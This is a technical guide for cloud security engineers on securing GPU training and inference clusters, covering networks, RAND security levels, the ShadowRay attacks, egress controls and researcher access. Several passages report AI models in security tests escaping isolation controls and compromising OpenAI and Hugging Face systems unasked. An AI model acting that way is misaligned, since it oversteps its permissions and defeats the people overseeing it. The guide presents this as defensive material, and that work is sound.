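# Moving from cloud infrastructure security to securing GPU training and inference clusters

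## What a GPU cluster contains and what has to be protected in it

A GPU cluster is a group of servers joined by a network fast enough for them to work together on a single calculation. Each server holds several accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same work. AI companies use clusters to train models and to run them. During training, a program makes predictions about text or images, measures its errors and adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, to reduce those errors. This takes weeks or months. During inference, the cluster uses the finished model to answer requests, and the weights stay fixed.

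Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model, which is the main reason companies now ask engineers who have secured cloud platforms and enterprise fleets to secure GPU clusters too. Much of what those engineers know still applies, since a cluster consists largely of Linux servers, storage and identity systems. The unfamiliar parts are easiest to see by following one job through the cluster.

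### A training job, from submission to checkpoint

A researcher packages training code and its libraries into a container image and submits it to a scheduler, usually Slurm or Kubernetes, with a request for, say, 2,000 servers. Slurm comes from scientific supercomputing, where users log in to a shared machine and queue jobs under ordinary Unix accounts. Kubernetes comes from web services, and operators extend it to start all parts of a job together or none of them. Either scheduler holds the job until enough servers are free and then starts the processes, commonly one per accelerator. The processes need credentials to read data and write results.

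The server, or host, has the usual processors, memory and disks, and runs Linux. A common design adds eight accelerators, each with its own fast memory, and several network cards. In *Part II*, a study of how to build monitoring hardware into AI systems, Petrie and Aarne (2025) note that several components within an accelerator typically run their own firmware and that different manufacturers make them. They add that NVIDIA lets other companies' devices read accelerator memory directly unless the operator has switched on the chip's confidential-computing mode. They were looking for a place to attach a monitor, but a thief's device in a spare slot might read the memory the same way.

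Three networks now come into play. Oracle, which rents out clusters of this kind, separates them by purpose:

- The front-end network links hosts to storage, to internal services and, where the operator allows it, to the internet. It is the ordinary data-centre network, and the training data arrives over it.
- The back-end network links hosts to one another. It carries remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory, accelerator memory included, without involving that machine's operating system. The technology is either InfiniBand, which comes from supercomputing and adds about 500 nanoseconds per switch, or RoCE, which runs RDMA over Ethernet.
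- The accelerator interconnect, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, joins the chips inside one host or a few neighbouring ones. It is faster still, and a chip can load from and store to another chip's memory.

Training then proceeds in steps of a few seconds or so. Each accelerator works on its own slice of the data or its own part of the model and computes how the weights should change. The accelerators exchange and combine these results over the interconnect and the back-end network before the next step begins.

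The job periodically saves a checkpoint. Each host writes its share of the weights to shared storage, along with the extra state needed to resume the job. If a host fails, the whole job goes back to the last checkpoint. The final checkpoint, without the extra state, is the model, so a long run leaves nearly finished copies of the model in storage.

Each server also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), which the job never uses. The BMC is a small separate computer with its own firmware that can power the server on and off, reinstall its operating system and monitor it remotely. Operators usually connect these controllers through a management network, which is not among the three that Oracle lists. An intruder who controls the BMC has a good chance of gaining control of the host too.

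### An inference request

Before any request arrives, an inference server fetches the model's weights from storage and loads them into accelerator memory, where they stay for as long as the service runs. A large model needs several accelerators, sometimes spread across several servers, and the operator runs many such groups side by side.

A customer's request arrives from the internet at a gateway, which checks the customer's key and usage limits. Filters may inspect the text, and a router sends the request to a group of accelerators with spare capacity. The accelerators process the whole prompt, keep the intermediate results in memory and produce the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, reading the weights again for every token. The answer returns through the gateway, perhaps after another filter, and the service writes a log entry.

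An operator can largely isolate a training cluster from the outside world, but a public inference service has to accept requests from the public while the weights are in memory. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) identifies this need for constant online availability as a limit on how far a developer can isolate a model. It lists five environments that need protection: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public service, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises. The same weights may well be in several of these at once.

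### Where the resemblance to a web fleet ends

A web service runs on thousands of interchangeable machines, so an engineer can restart a few at a time without customers noticing. The machines in a training job run in lockstep. If a monitoring agent slows one of 2,000 hosts by 5 percent, the other 1,999 wait for it at every step, and the run loses 5 percent of its throughput, equivalent to 800 of its 16,000 accelerators. Removing a suspect host to examine it is worse, because the job stops and has to restart from its last checkpoint.

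The machines are also often bare metal, meaning the user gets the whole server, with administrator rights and no hypervisor underneath. Oracle's engineers explain that a customer with root access can drive the network card directly, and so can send management traffic, impersonate another machine or flood the network's controller. On RoCE, the engineers could keep a host off the back-end network until it had authenticated. InfiniBand has no such admission step. Its designers assumed a single trusted organisation, so its controller, the subnet manager, communicates with the hosts over the same network it configures, and a label on each packet, the partition key, separates groups of machines. A company that owns its cluster and has no outside tenants still has this problem, because its researchers and whatever code they run are in the tenant's position.

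Researchers change that code daily, and may edit a training script in the morning and run it in the afternoon on the machines that hold the weights. Web companies, by contrast, put software through review and a release process, then run the same build across the fleet. RAND advises developers who want protection against organised crime and insiders to keep code that touches the weights small, with only simple forms of access and as little outside code as possible. Researchers' wish to change code quickly and the security team's wish to restrict it are both reasonable, but the conflict between them is likely to cause much of the friction between the two groups.

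A service can decrypt a single row of a customer database when it needs it, but a model needs its weights in memory, in a form the chips can compute with, before it produces anything. Encrypting the disk therefore protects the weights from someone who steals it, but on today's ordinary set-ups does little against someone who controls the host while the model runs. RAND relies on two things that favour the defender. The weight file is large, in the terabytes for leading models, so copying it takes time and shows up on the network. And although many people use a model, few need to read the raw file.

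### What attackers want

RAND explains the appeal of stealing weights by comparing the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to run a model for a thousand tokens. A thief pays only to run the model, but also needs its architecture, which might be inferable from the structure of the weights. The figures are from 2024 and the models have since been overtaken, though nothing suggests that the gap between training and running costs has closed. States, industrial spies and criminal groups all have reason to want the weights. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on protecting AI systems against states, adds that whoever holds stolen weights can also remove the safety training, which a paying customer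 of the public service cannot do.

Training code and methods interest a narrower group, made up of rival developers and states that already have their own clusters. Thiergart observes that a valuable method can be a couple of lines of code. An engineer can memorise that and leave with it. RAND has since studied these "algorithmic insights" separately and judges them harder to protect than weights, because knowledge of them is spread across an organisation.

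Much training data comes from public sources or commercial sellers, so a thief often gains little that money could not buy. An attacker who can alter the data gains more. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, counts a model's inputs among the critical assets because an attacker could use them to poison the model or plant a backdoor. It also counts the model's outputs, because a competitor can train a copy of the model on them.

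The integrity of the training run also has to be protected, because a saboteur can damage it without stealing anything. The most likely saboteur is a rival state. In her talk, Thiergart argued that the motive for sabotage grows as rivals draw level, because a developer that has caught up has less to gain from stealing and more from slowing the other side down. She also warned of covert sabotage that shows up only as gradual underperformance. She gave no example of such an attack on a training run, so her argument rests on motive. The risk is still a serious one for engineers, because large runs often fail from ordinary faults and a small corruption would be easy to mistake for one.

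An operator should also protect the compute itself. Cloud engineers will recognise the attacker, a criminal who finds a leaked key and uses it to mine cryptocurrency or resell the machine time. This thief has no interest in models and needs far less skill than the other attackers, but the same stolen credential might also give access to the weights.

Some attackers want to use a model and don't need its weights file. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key from the AI developer Anthropic. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, but took no weights. The path stayed open for several weeks until an outside tip arrived in April 2026.

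An attack can also start from a model running inside the cluster. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company's own models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, and nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. For cluster design, such a model counts as an insider because it already has an account, a network connection and the ability to run code.

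### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. Only five are specific to AI: existing flaws in machine-learning software, deliberate tampering with its supply chain, prompts that trigger code execution, and two ways of copying a model through its answers. The other 33 range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to wiretaps, bribery and armed break-ins. An experienced infrastructure engineer already knows most of these.

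The experts also scored how feasible each attack is for five classes of attacker. They rated eight of the attacks as likely infeasible for anyone below the level of capable states. They agreed fairly well about ordinary digital attacks and weaker attackers, but disagreed about what the strongest states can do, especially about side channels (leaks through power use, radio emissions and the like) and access to large stocks of unknown software flaws.

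From the attacker classes RAND derived five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level names the attacker that a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the system can likely stop | A measure that belongs to the level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access control and an access log for sensitive assets |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights stay on servers, and the company tracks every copy |
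| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits how fast data can leave weight storage |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No connection to outside networks (Thiergart and colleagues' draft) |

The last step, to SL5, is large. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker at that level as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

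RAND offers the levels as guidance, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. They measure only protection against the theft of weights. RAND left data poisoning, integrity and availability out of scope, so a developer could meet SL4 and still be vulnerable to sabotage. The SL5 draft does cover integrity and availability. For SL3, the middle level, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 specific controls against 31 attack vectors. RAND's researchers think a developer can implement them step by step within six to 12 months.

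### Where developers stand

No public measurement exists of which security levels developers have reached. In May 2025 Thiergart offered what she said was an estimate, that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, a few might have begun on SL4, and some were much lower. She works with these companies' security staff, so her guess is better informed than most, but a listener could not check it.

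*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay written after the release of Mythos Preview, gives a newer estimate that puts the leading companies at "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It offers no evidence for the overall rating, but it notes that some of Anthropic's measures resemble SL4, such as running only approved programs and capping outgoing bandwidth. However, Anthropic enforces the cap in the network, while SL4 specifies hardware enforcement. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards says that its weight security is aimed at non-state attackers, which roughly fits SL3.

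The two estimates suggest progress of perhaps half a level in a year, but two informal judgements by different people could differ by that much with no progress at all. The evidence is firmer for SL5, the top of the scale. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force that Thiergart co-leads, states that current best practice does not reach SL5. Anthropic reports that it has built prototypes of air-gapped working, cut off from outside networks, mainly to learn how much they would reduce productivity, and that it did not address matching physical security.

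### Cloud assumptions that fail here

| What a cloud engineer may assume | What holds in a cluster |
|---|---|
| Machines can restart a few at a time. | One restart can stop a job that spans thousands of machines. |
| A small slowdown on one host stays on that host. | The slowest host sets the pace for all of them. |
| A hypervisor separates users from the hardware. | Users often have root on the bare server and can drive its network cards. |
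| The host's operating system sees the traffic. | RDMA reads and writes memory without involving it. |
| Network control traffic runs apart from users' traffic. | InfiniBand's controller shares the network with the hosts it manages. |
| Hardening the operating system secures the server. | Accelerators, network cards and the BMC each run firmware of their own. |
| Only reviewed, released code reaches sensitive machines. | Researchers run new code next to the weights every day. |
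| Encryption on disk protects the most valuable data. | The weights sit in memory, ready for use, whenever the model runs. |

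## Applying familiar cloud controls to the ordinary parts of the cluster

Familiar controls still work on a cluster's servers, storage and service accounts, but a company that rents its cluster cannot log in to large parts of it. The security team therefore first needs to establish who operates each layer. Otherwise it may write policy for a controller that the provider operates, or leave something unsecured that the provider expects the customer to secure.

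### Who operates each layer

CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPU clusters, runs the building, the networks, the hardware, the operating-system image, the drivers and the Kubernetes control plane, which is the software that schedules and tracks everything in the cluster. Customers are responsible for their jobs, container images, network policies and data. CoreWeave tells them it does not protect the data they keep in its storage. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model* assigns the operator of a GPU cloud similar responsibilities, from the host operating system down to the physical security of the site.

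The line moves with the kind of rental. The table gives the usual arrangement, and a contract may change any row.

| Layer | Rented virtual machines | Rented bare metal | Own data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | Provider | Usually none | Own team, if there is one |
| Subnet manager | Provider | Provider | Own team |
| BMC | Provider | Provider | Own team |
| Firmware | Provider | Provider, though a customer with root may be able to alter some of it | Own team, using the manufacturers' images |
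| Storage keys | Provider, unless the customer opts to manage them | Provider, unless the customer opts to manage them | Own team |

Customers have the most choice over storage keys. CoreWeave lets them manage their own keys for its object storage. The storage service still encrypts the data, so the provider's software handles the key while serving a request. Customer-managed keys therefore help if someone later obtains the stored data, but much less if an attacker controls the provider's live systems.

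Bare metal blurs the division of responsibility between provider and customer for firmware and the operating system. In Google Cloud's *Shared responsibility model* for a bare-metal appliance, Google assumes that customers' workloads can reach the host's operating system and might change its settings. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that the leading AI developers nevertheless prefer to rent bare metal ("neoclouds" are the newer companies that rent out GPUs). These developers generally give the provider read-only access to their systems. They probably prefer bare metal because a customer who rents whole machines doesn't share a host with other customers or have to trust the provider's hypervisor.

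Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds, tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. Their results are a good reason to check the provider's side of the table. They found BMC networks open to customers and Kubernetes control planes shared by several customers. On one cluster, a single key held by the provider gave root access to every host. They don't say how many providers had each fault, so it's unclear how common each one is.

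In the worst case the researchers describe, several minor faults combined. The provider ran one control plane for several customers on software more than two years out of date. It did not properly block traffic between customers by default, and it had left the kubelet, the agent that starts containers on each server, reachable from the internet. The researchers used these faults to run code in a second customer account, which they also owned. Another provider gave each customer a monitoring dashboard that showed only that customer's machines, but the access token behind it gave access to every customer's data, including that of banks and a national intelligence agency.

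Nanos and colleagues found many of these faults with ordinary tools from inside a customer's account. A new customer can do the same with the provider's permission. Before copying any weights to its hosts, it should at least test whether they can reach the BMC network or other customers' machines.

### What exposed Ray clusters lost

The best-documented attacks on AI clusters required no knowledge of accelerators. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs across many machines, and researchers use it for training and inference. A Ray cluster has a head node that accepts jobs over the network, and for most of Ray's history it did not authenticate the senders. According to Google Cloud's engineers, anyone who can send the head node a request can have it run their code.

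Ray's maintainers intended this, and their documentation instructs operators to enforce security and isolation outside the cluster, on a controlled network. Many users never read those instructions, or started from a template that made the head node listen on every network interface. When outside researchers reported the missing check as a vulnerability in 2023, the maintainers disputed it. Many vulnerability scanners skip disputed entries, so security teams whose clusters were open to the internet got no warning.

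Oligo Security's *ShadowRay*, published in March 2024, reported thousands of exposed servers and hundreds of compromised clusters, with the earliest sign of intrusion in September 2023. The attackers mostly installed cryptocurrency miners. They also stole password hashes, and the machines they controlled held database passwords, SSH keys and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Some clusters had administrator rights over the Kubernetes installation they ran on.

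The second campaign was larger. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), also written at Oligo, reports more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet in one place and more than 230,000 in another. Some were honeypots, which researchers set up to attract attackers, and the article gives no total for compromised servers. The attackers submitted a job to the head node and used Ray's scheduler to run it on every machine in the cluster. To avoid notice, they used only about 60 percent of the processors and hid their GPU use from Ray's dashboard.

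Lumelsky and Elbaz report that these attackers took computing time and database credentials. On one server, the researchers also found a shared drive with a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. The attackers could have copied it, though Lumelsky and Elbaz don't show that they did. Oligo sells software that detects such intrusions, so it has an interest in alarming readers, but the screenshots of job histories and reverse shells in both reports would be hard to explain if the intrusions hadn't happened.

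Ray has since added optional token authentication, which Saglam (2025) announced in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.61 is the first to turn it on by default for every cluster, so an engineer who takes over an older cluster has to turn it on. Every machine and user of a cluster shares the same token, which never expires and crosses the network in plain text unless the operator adds encryption. The token also doesn't address other flaws in Ray. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reported that in August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix a different Ray vulnerability that attackers were already using.

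A firewall that blocked connections from the internet would have stopped the attackers in both campaigns from submitting jobs. If that had failed, blocking outbound traffic would have cut them off from their payloads and mining pools, and short-lived credentials would have been less useful to them. These are ordinary cloud controls, but each needs some adjustment for a training cluster.

### Identity for jobs as well as services

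OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) outlines how the company protected its research clusters. OpenAI has since changed its set-up, but the outline covers most of the controls in this section. It starts with identity. OpenAI used Microsoft's Entra ID to verify people and Kubernetes roles to restrict what each workload could do, and added a service through which staff could request temporary access.

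Programs need their own identities. Many cloud companies use SPIFFE, a standard for naming workloads, with SPIRE, the software that issues the credentials. An agent on each host identifies the container and service account a process belongs to and gives the process a certificate that lasts perhaps an hour. Services then connect using mutual TLS, in which each presents its certificate to the other. CoreWeave documents this combination for its Kubernetes clusters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company now requires its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate.

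Each job in a training cluster needs its own identity, just as a service does. A Slurm job normally runs under the researcher's Unix account with all of that person's permissions, so a bad library in one experiment can read the data from all of the researcher's other experiments. Giving each job an identity that can only read its own dataset and write to its own checkpoint directory is safer. This takes some work to set up because the scheduler has to create the identity when the job starts and remove it when the job ends.

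Short-lived certificates can also break long training runs. A certificate may expire after an hour during a run that lasts six weeks, and plenty of research code reads its credentials only once, at the start. Such a job works until the first renewal, then fails because it is still using the old certificate. Engineers can catch this by running a small job past the expiry time before they enforce short-lived certificates on a large one.

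Mutual TLS protects connections on the front-end network, but RDMA traffic on the back-end network bypasses it. The SPIRE agent relies on the host's kernel, so a researcher with root on a bare-metal server can impersonate any job on that server. Large training jobs usually don't share hosts, which limits the damage as long as the host's own identity has no access to other projects' data.

### Blocking outbound traffic by default

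OpenAI's 2024 outline describes blocking outbound traffic by default, so that a workload could reach only the external addresses on an allowlist. The company kept the list short by using private links, which give a cloud service such as a storage account an address inside the customer's network, so traffic to the service needs no route to the internet. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Neither company has said how many exceptions it makes, and the strength of the control depends on them.

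ShadowRay's second campaign shows how an allowlist can fail. The attackers first delivered their programs from GitLab and, after GitLab removed their account, from GitHub. Researchers regularly fetch code from GitHub, so a company might well allow it, and its allowlist would then have let the attackers' download through. Similarly, if the allowlist permits a cloud provider's whole storage service, a thief can upload stolen files to a personal account there. A private link to one named account prevents this, as long as the public route to the storage service stays closed.

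DNS, which turns names into addresses, needs its own rule. In the 2024 campaign, the attackers' code looked up a name under a domain they monitored, and they could tell from the lookup alone which machine they had reached. Such a query normally goes to the company's own DNS server, which forwards it, so a firewall that blocks the job's direct route to the internet doesn't stop it. The server should refuse to resolve names that aren't on the allowlist. An allowlist doesn't limit traffic volume, so the cluster also needs bandwidth caps.

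A user with root on a bare-metal host can delete the host's firewall rules, so a second copy has to run somewhere the user can't change, such as a network firewall or a separate processor on the network card. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes new network controls designed on this principle. A single compromised workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

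### A default-deny policy for a training namespace

Suppose a 2,000-server job runs in a Kubernetes namespace, which is a named area of a cluster with its own permissions. The engineer creates a network policy that permits no traffic into or out of any pod in the namespace (a pod is one or more containers that run together). The job can't do useful work under this policy, so the engineer then allows the traffic it needs.

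| Traffic to allow | Why the job needs it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| DNS, to the internal server only | The code finds every other service by name | Everything seems to be down at once |
| Pods of the same job, in both directions | The processes find one another over ordinary TCP before RDMA starts | The job hangs at the start |
| Scheduler and Kubernetes API | The launcher counts the workers and replaces failed ones | Workers start but never join, or a restart fails |
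| Storage, for reading and writing | The job loads data and saves checkpoints | The job may run until its first checkpoint and then stop |
| Package mirror | Start-up scripts install libraries | The script fails with a download error |
| Telemetry, in both directions | Some collectors fetch metrics from the pods; log agents send data out | Dashboards go blank while the job runs on |
| Identity and key services | The job renews its credentials | The job fails an hour or more after it starts |

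The container image will still download on the first day, because the host fetches it and the policy applies only to pods. The first expensive failure is likely to be a hang, which happens if the engineer has forgotten to let the pods reach one another. Each process then waits for the others until it times out. With a timeout of 30 minutes and eight accelerators per server, that wastes 8,000 accelerator-hours, and the hang looks like a fault in the high-speed network. It makes sense to try the policy on two servers first.

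The researchers then start to complain. One script installs a library from the public Python index, another fetches a dataset from Hugging Face, and a third sends results to a commercial tracking service. The security team probably didn't know about half of these connections, so it can use the complaints as an inventory. Most of the connections can be redirected to internal copies. The rest can go through a proxy as exceptions, each with a named owner and an expiry date. The proxy checks the destination's name, which standard Kubernetes policies can't do because they work only with addresses and labels.

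Some failures appear only after a job has been running for a while. For example, a job that can read from storage but not write to it runs normally until it tries to save, and by then the team has stopped watching. A proper test therefore has to save a checkpoint, kill a process, resume from the checkpoint and keep running until the credentials renew.

The policy can also silently block nothing, because Kubernetes accepts a network policy even if the installed network software doesn't enforce it. The engineer should therefore try a forbidden connection from inside a pod and confirm that it fails. The policy usually doesn't apply to pods that use the host's network, and it doesn't apply to RDMA traffic at all. Network policies are also additive, so anyone who can create a second policy can allow traffic that the first one blocked. Researchers who administer their own namespace often have that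 permission without knowing it.

Standard Kubernetes has no log-only mode for these policies, but some network plugins add one. Logging real jobs in this mode for a week will reveal most of the missing exceptions. The engineer can then enforce the policy on new jobs and leave running ones alone, since the security team will lose more goodwill by stopping a long run by mistake than by waiting another week. Some platforms set up these controls so that researchers don't have to. Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* describes a version of its OpenShift AI platform that automatically applies network isolation, authentication and access rules to every Ray cluster.

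### Package mirrors and other shared services

A package mirror is an internal server that holds copies of public software. Once the engineer has blocked internet access, every job depends on it. Many mirrors fetch a missing package from the internet when a job requests it. Such a mirror accepts requests from the least trusted code in the company and can reach the internet, so an attacker who takes control of it can bypass the allowlist. If jobs can also upload to the mirror, one job can plant a malicious package for others to install.

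The same reasoning applies to artifact stores, shared notebooks and log collectors. In a cluster with strict egress rules, these are among the few systems with connections outside the cluster, so they deserve faster patching and closer attention than the training hosts, although cloud engineers tend to treat them as background infrastructure.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during security tests. Both described changes to their infrastructure in August. OpenAI removed shared services that it considered potentially vulnerable and reduced standing privileges. Anthropic retired shared internal services and old infrastructure configurations, and tightened the isolation around its workloads. Neither company named the services. OpenAI had already been blocking egress by default for at least two years, so its changes suggest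 that blocking egress isn't enough when jobs behind the block share poorly defended services.

A cluster needs a package source, but an engineer can split it into an importer outside the cluster and a store inside. The importer downloads packages, scans them and passes approved ones to the store. The store has no route to the internet, and jobs can only read from it. This delays anyone who needs a new library. If approval takes days, researchers will copy the code into their container images by hand and nobody will scan it, so popular packages should be approved automatically within minutes.

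OpenAI also changed which workloads need a sandbox, an environment that isolates a program from the rest of the system. In 2024 it used gVisor, which puts an extra software layer between a container and the host's kernel, for some higher-risk tasks. It now requires stronger isolation for anything that runs model-written or other untrusted code. The rule also covers software that could be compromised while processing a model's output. That would presumably include a script that unpacks and grades a file the model produced, which few cloud engineers would have thought needed such isolation.

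Making these changes late took a lot of work. OpenAI paused model inference in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed the workloads one at a time. A significant number were still waiting on 18 August. Anthropic says that it began most of its hardening in April, before the incidents, and that it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, but they give a fair idea of the effort needed to move thousands of existing jobs to new rules. A company that sets the rules before its cluster fills up should need far less.

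### Admission rules for containers that need devices

When someone submits a pod, Kubernetes can pass the request through an admission controller, which accepts, changes or rejects it before anything starts. OpenAI's 2024 outline mentions such policies as a baseline for container privileges and network access. On a web platform the rules can be strict, because an ordinary service has no business with the host's devices. Training jobs break several of these rules for legitimate reasons:

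- They need accelerators and RDMA network cards, which appear on the host as devices. A Kubernetes device plugin can hand a container only the devices assigned to it. Some recipes use a privileged container instead, which gives the job every device on the host and most of root's powers.
- RDMA requires memory that the operating system won't move, so the container may need a permission called IPC_LOCK. Kubernetes' standard "baseline" rules refuse it.
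- Processes on the same host exchange data through shared memory. Containers usually get 64 megabytes by default, and a training job may need many gigabytes. The common shortcut is to share the host's own memory area. A memory-backed volume with a size limit does the job without crossing the container's boundary.
- Some recipes put the pod on the host's network so that it can find the RDMA cards. A second network interface inside the pod usually works too, and the network policy on the front-end network stays in force.

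If the engineer applies the standard rules unchanged, training stops, and someone will exempt the whole namespace to restart it. A separate rule for training namespaces is better, because it can permit assigned devices, IPC_LOCK and a size-limited shared-memory volume while rejecting privileged containers and access to host directories and the host's network. Slurm has no admission controller, but its job-submission plugins can reject requests, and Linux control groups can restrict each job to its assigned devices.

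Admission rules check the settings a pod requests, and a pod running a malicious image may request nothing unusual. Nanos and colleagues tested clusters for a flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit, the software that connects containers to GPUs. In vulnerable versions, an image could set one environment variable and gain root on the host as the container started. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in 2025, but the test still worked at several providers in 2026. Containers at those providers ran inside virtual machines, which the testers did not try to escape. The toolkit has to be current, and the cluster should accept images only from an internal registry that scans them. A person can't approve each image because the cluster's researchers build new ones every day.

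### Secrets and infrastructure code

The 2024 outline puts credentials in a key management service, where only authorised workloads and users can retrieve them. Research code tends to keep them in environment variables, because that is the quickest way to get a token to several thousand processes. Every library in those processes can then read the token, and error reports often copy it into logs. The ShadowRay attackers found many credentials in environment variables. Ray's documentation recommends storing the cluster token in a file because other code can read an environment variable, yet Ray's Kubernetes operator puts the token in one automatically.

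A job with its own identity can fetch a temporary credential when it needs one, and the key service can stop issuing them once the job has ended. Researchers will accept this more readily if a small library fetches and renews the credentials for them. Customers of a managed Kubernetes service have another reason to use a separate key service. Kubernetes stores its built-in "secrets" in the control plane's database, and on a cloud like CoreWeave the provider runs that database.

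The practice of reviewing infrastructure code carries over almost unchanged. OpenAI required several people to approve a change before it reached the deployment branch, restricted who could start infrastructure pipelines, and reapplied the expected configuration several times a day. Anthropic has added an automated review of infrastructure changes before they merge. Research code changes too often for such a review, which should instead cover whatever defines the limits on that code, such as network policies, admission rules, base images and the importer's list of packages. Researchers can then change their experiments freely and need a reviewer only to change the limits. OpenAI's outline also allows exceptions when other safeguards are in place. This is realistic for a research organisation, but exceptions accumulate unless someone removes them.

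Restarting one server stops the whole job, so approved updates to the host image or drivers have to wait for a gap between jobs or a planned stop after a checkpoint. CoreWeave lets customers choose when to install a new image and which driver version to keep, and forces an upgrade only when a version reaches the end of its support. A team with a deadline will be tempted to postpone every update until then. Before training starts, the security team should agree with the researchers on which flaws are serious enough to stop a run, because agreement will be harder to reach once the run is under way.

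## Giving researchers broad access without permanent access to everything

Security engineers usually follow the principle of least privilege, giving each person or program only the permissions its work requires. On a production fleet, they do this with roles. An engineer who joins the payments team gets a role covering that team's databases and servers, and she keeps it until she changes teams. This works because her manager knows in advance what access the job requires, and because those needs stay the same for months.

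Research changes too quickly for anyone to list in advance everything an experiment will need. A researcher may clean training data one week and spend the next finding out why a run has become unstable. To compare her model with another team's, she has to read that team's checkpoints and often its data. If a job on 2,000 servers hangs, the quickest way to find the cause is to open a shell on a live host and look at the stuck process, because a restart destroys the evidence. OpenAI's 2024 outline names these diverse and fast-changing workloads as the reason research clusters are unusually hard to secure.

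If the security team applies production roles to researchers, they have to file a ticket each time they need new access. After waiting two days for one dataset, a researcher will sensibly ask for the broadest role available, and an administrator with a long queue will grant it. Hardly anyone asks to have a role removed, so after about a year most researchers can read nearly everything, as can anyone who steals one of their accounts.

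A researcher can be eligible for access to almost anything in the cluster while her account holds very little access at any given time. The security team needs to reduce standing access, which is permission that a person or program holds permanently instead of for one task and a limited time.

### Deciding what to restrict

Access restrictions are easier to maintain if they are based on the asset instead of the researcher's job title, because a model's sensitivity changes less often than a researcher's duties. A company may have thousands of models, but only a few would interest a serious thief. Every researcher can have access to the small experimental models. Everyone, including senior staff, needs approval to access the weights of frontier models, the company's most capable.

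Labelling the models is the difficult part. Training software can copy a model's label to its fine-tuned versions, so that a fine-tuned frontier model also counts as a frontier model. A small model trained on a frontier model's answers is harder to label, and a person has to decide whether it counts as one too.

Expiry dates limit how long a stolen account is useful. If a researcher needs frontier weights for two weeks a year, a permanent grant exposes them through her account for 52 weeks and a temporary one for two. Expiry also removes access that people no longer need after changing teams. However, removing someone from a group in the company directory when her grant expires doesn't close her open shell, disconnect a mounted drive or cancel a storage token that has 12 hours left. An engineer can test this by letting a grant expire while all three are active.

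Requiring two people to approve access protects against one approver being careless, bribed or hacked. It only helps if both understand the request, and a manager who approves 40 requests a week probably reads few of them. Two approvals therefore make sense for frontier model weights and little else. Emergencies need a separate process. An on-call engineer who has to fix a failing training run at 3 a.m. can get immediate access for an hour. This alerts the security team, and the next day someone reviews what she did.

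Approvals control who gets access, but not what those people copy afterwards. Many researchers who ask for weights don't need the file, because they only want to send the model prompts, score its answers or examine its internal state. A service can load the weights under its own identity and do these things for them. RAND expects this sort of interface at SL3. It takes engineering time, because new research keeps requiring functions that the service lacks. Letting researchers run their own code inside the process that holds the weights would save some of that work, but their code could then read the weights, which defeats the purpose of the interface.

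A company can also separate development from frontier work, as OpenAI did to some extent by creating a series of research environments. On a development cluster, researchers can have root and open shells freely because the models there are small. Tested code moves to the frontier cluster through a registry, but frontier weights never move to the development cluster. This separation leaves some accelerators idle, since the company can't shift machines between the clusters at will. Researchers also still need to do some debugging on the frontier cluster, because some bugs appear only when thousands of accelerators run together.

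A root shell on a host running a frontier model should require the same approval as access to the weights file, because root can read the memory of any process. A researcher who requests a shell often only wants to know where each process is stuck. A tool that collects stack traces (lists of the functions a program is in the middle of executing) from every host can show this without a shell, and probably faster.

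### How OpenAI's AccessManager handles a request

OpenAI built an internal service called AccessManager that combines several of these choices. Its 2024 outline describes roughly the following sequence:

1. A researcher searches for the resource she needs, such as a storage account.
2. A language model, GPT-4 at the time, suggests roles that would give her access to it.
3. She checks the suggestion and requests a role.
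4. AccessManager applies the policy for that resource, which can be strict or flexible, and sends the request to the approvers whom the policy specifies.
5. If the storage contains model weights, more than one person has to approve.
6. The researcher receives access. For sensitive resources it expires after a set period, and her account returns to an unprivileged state unless she renews.

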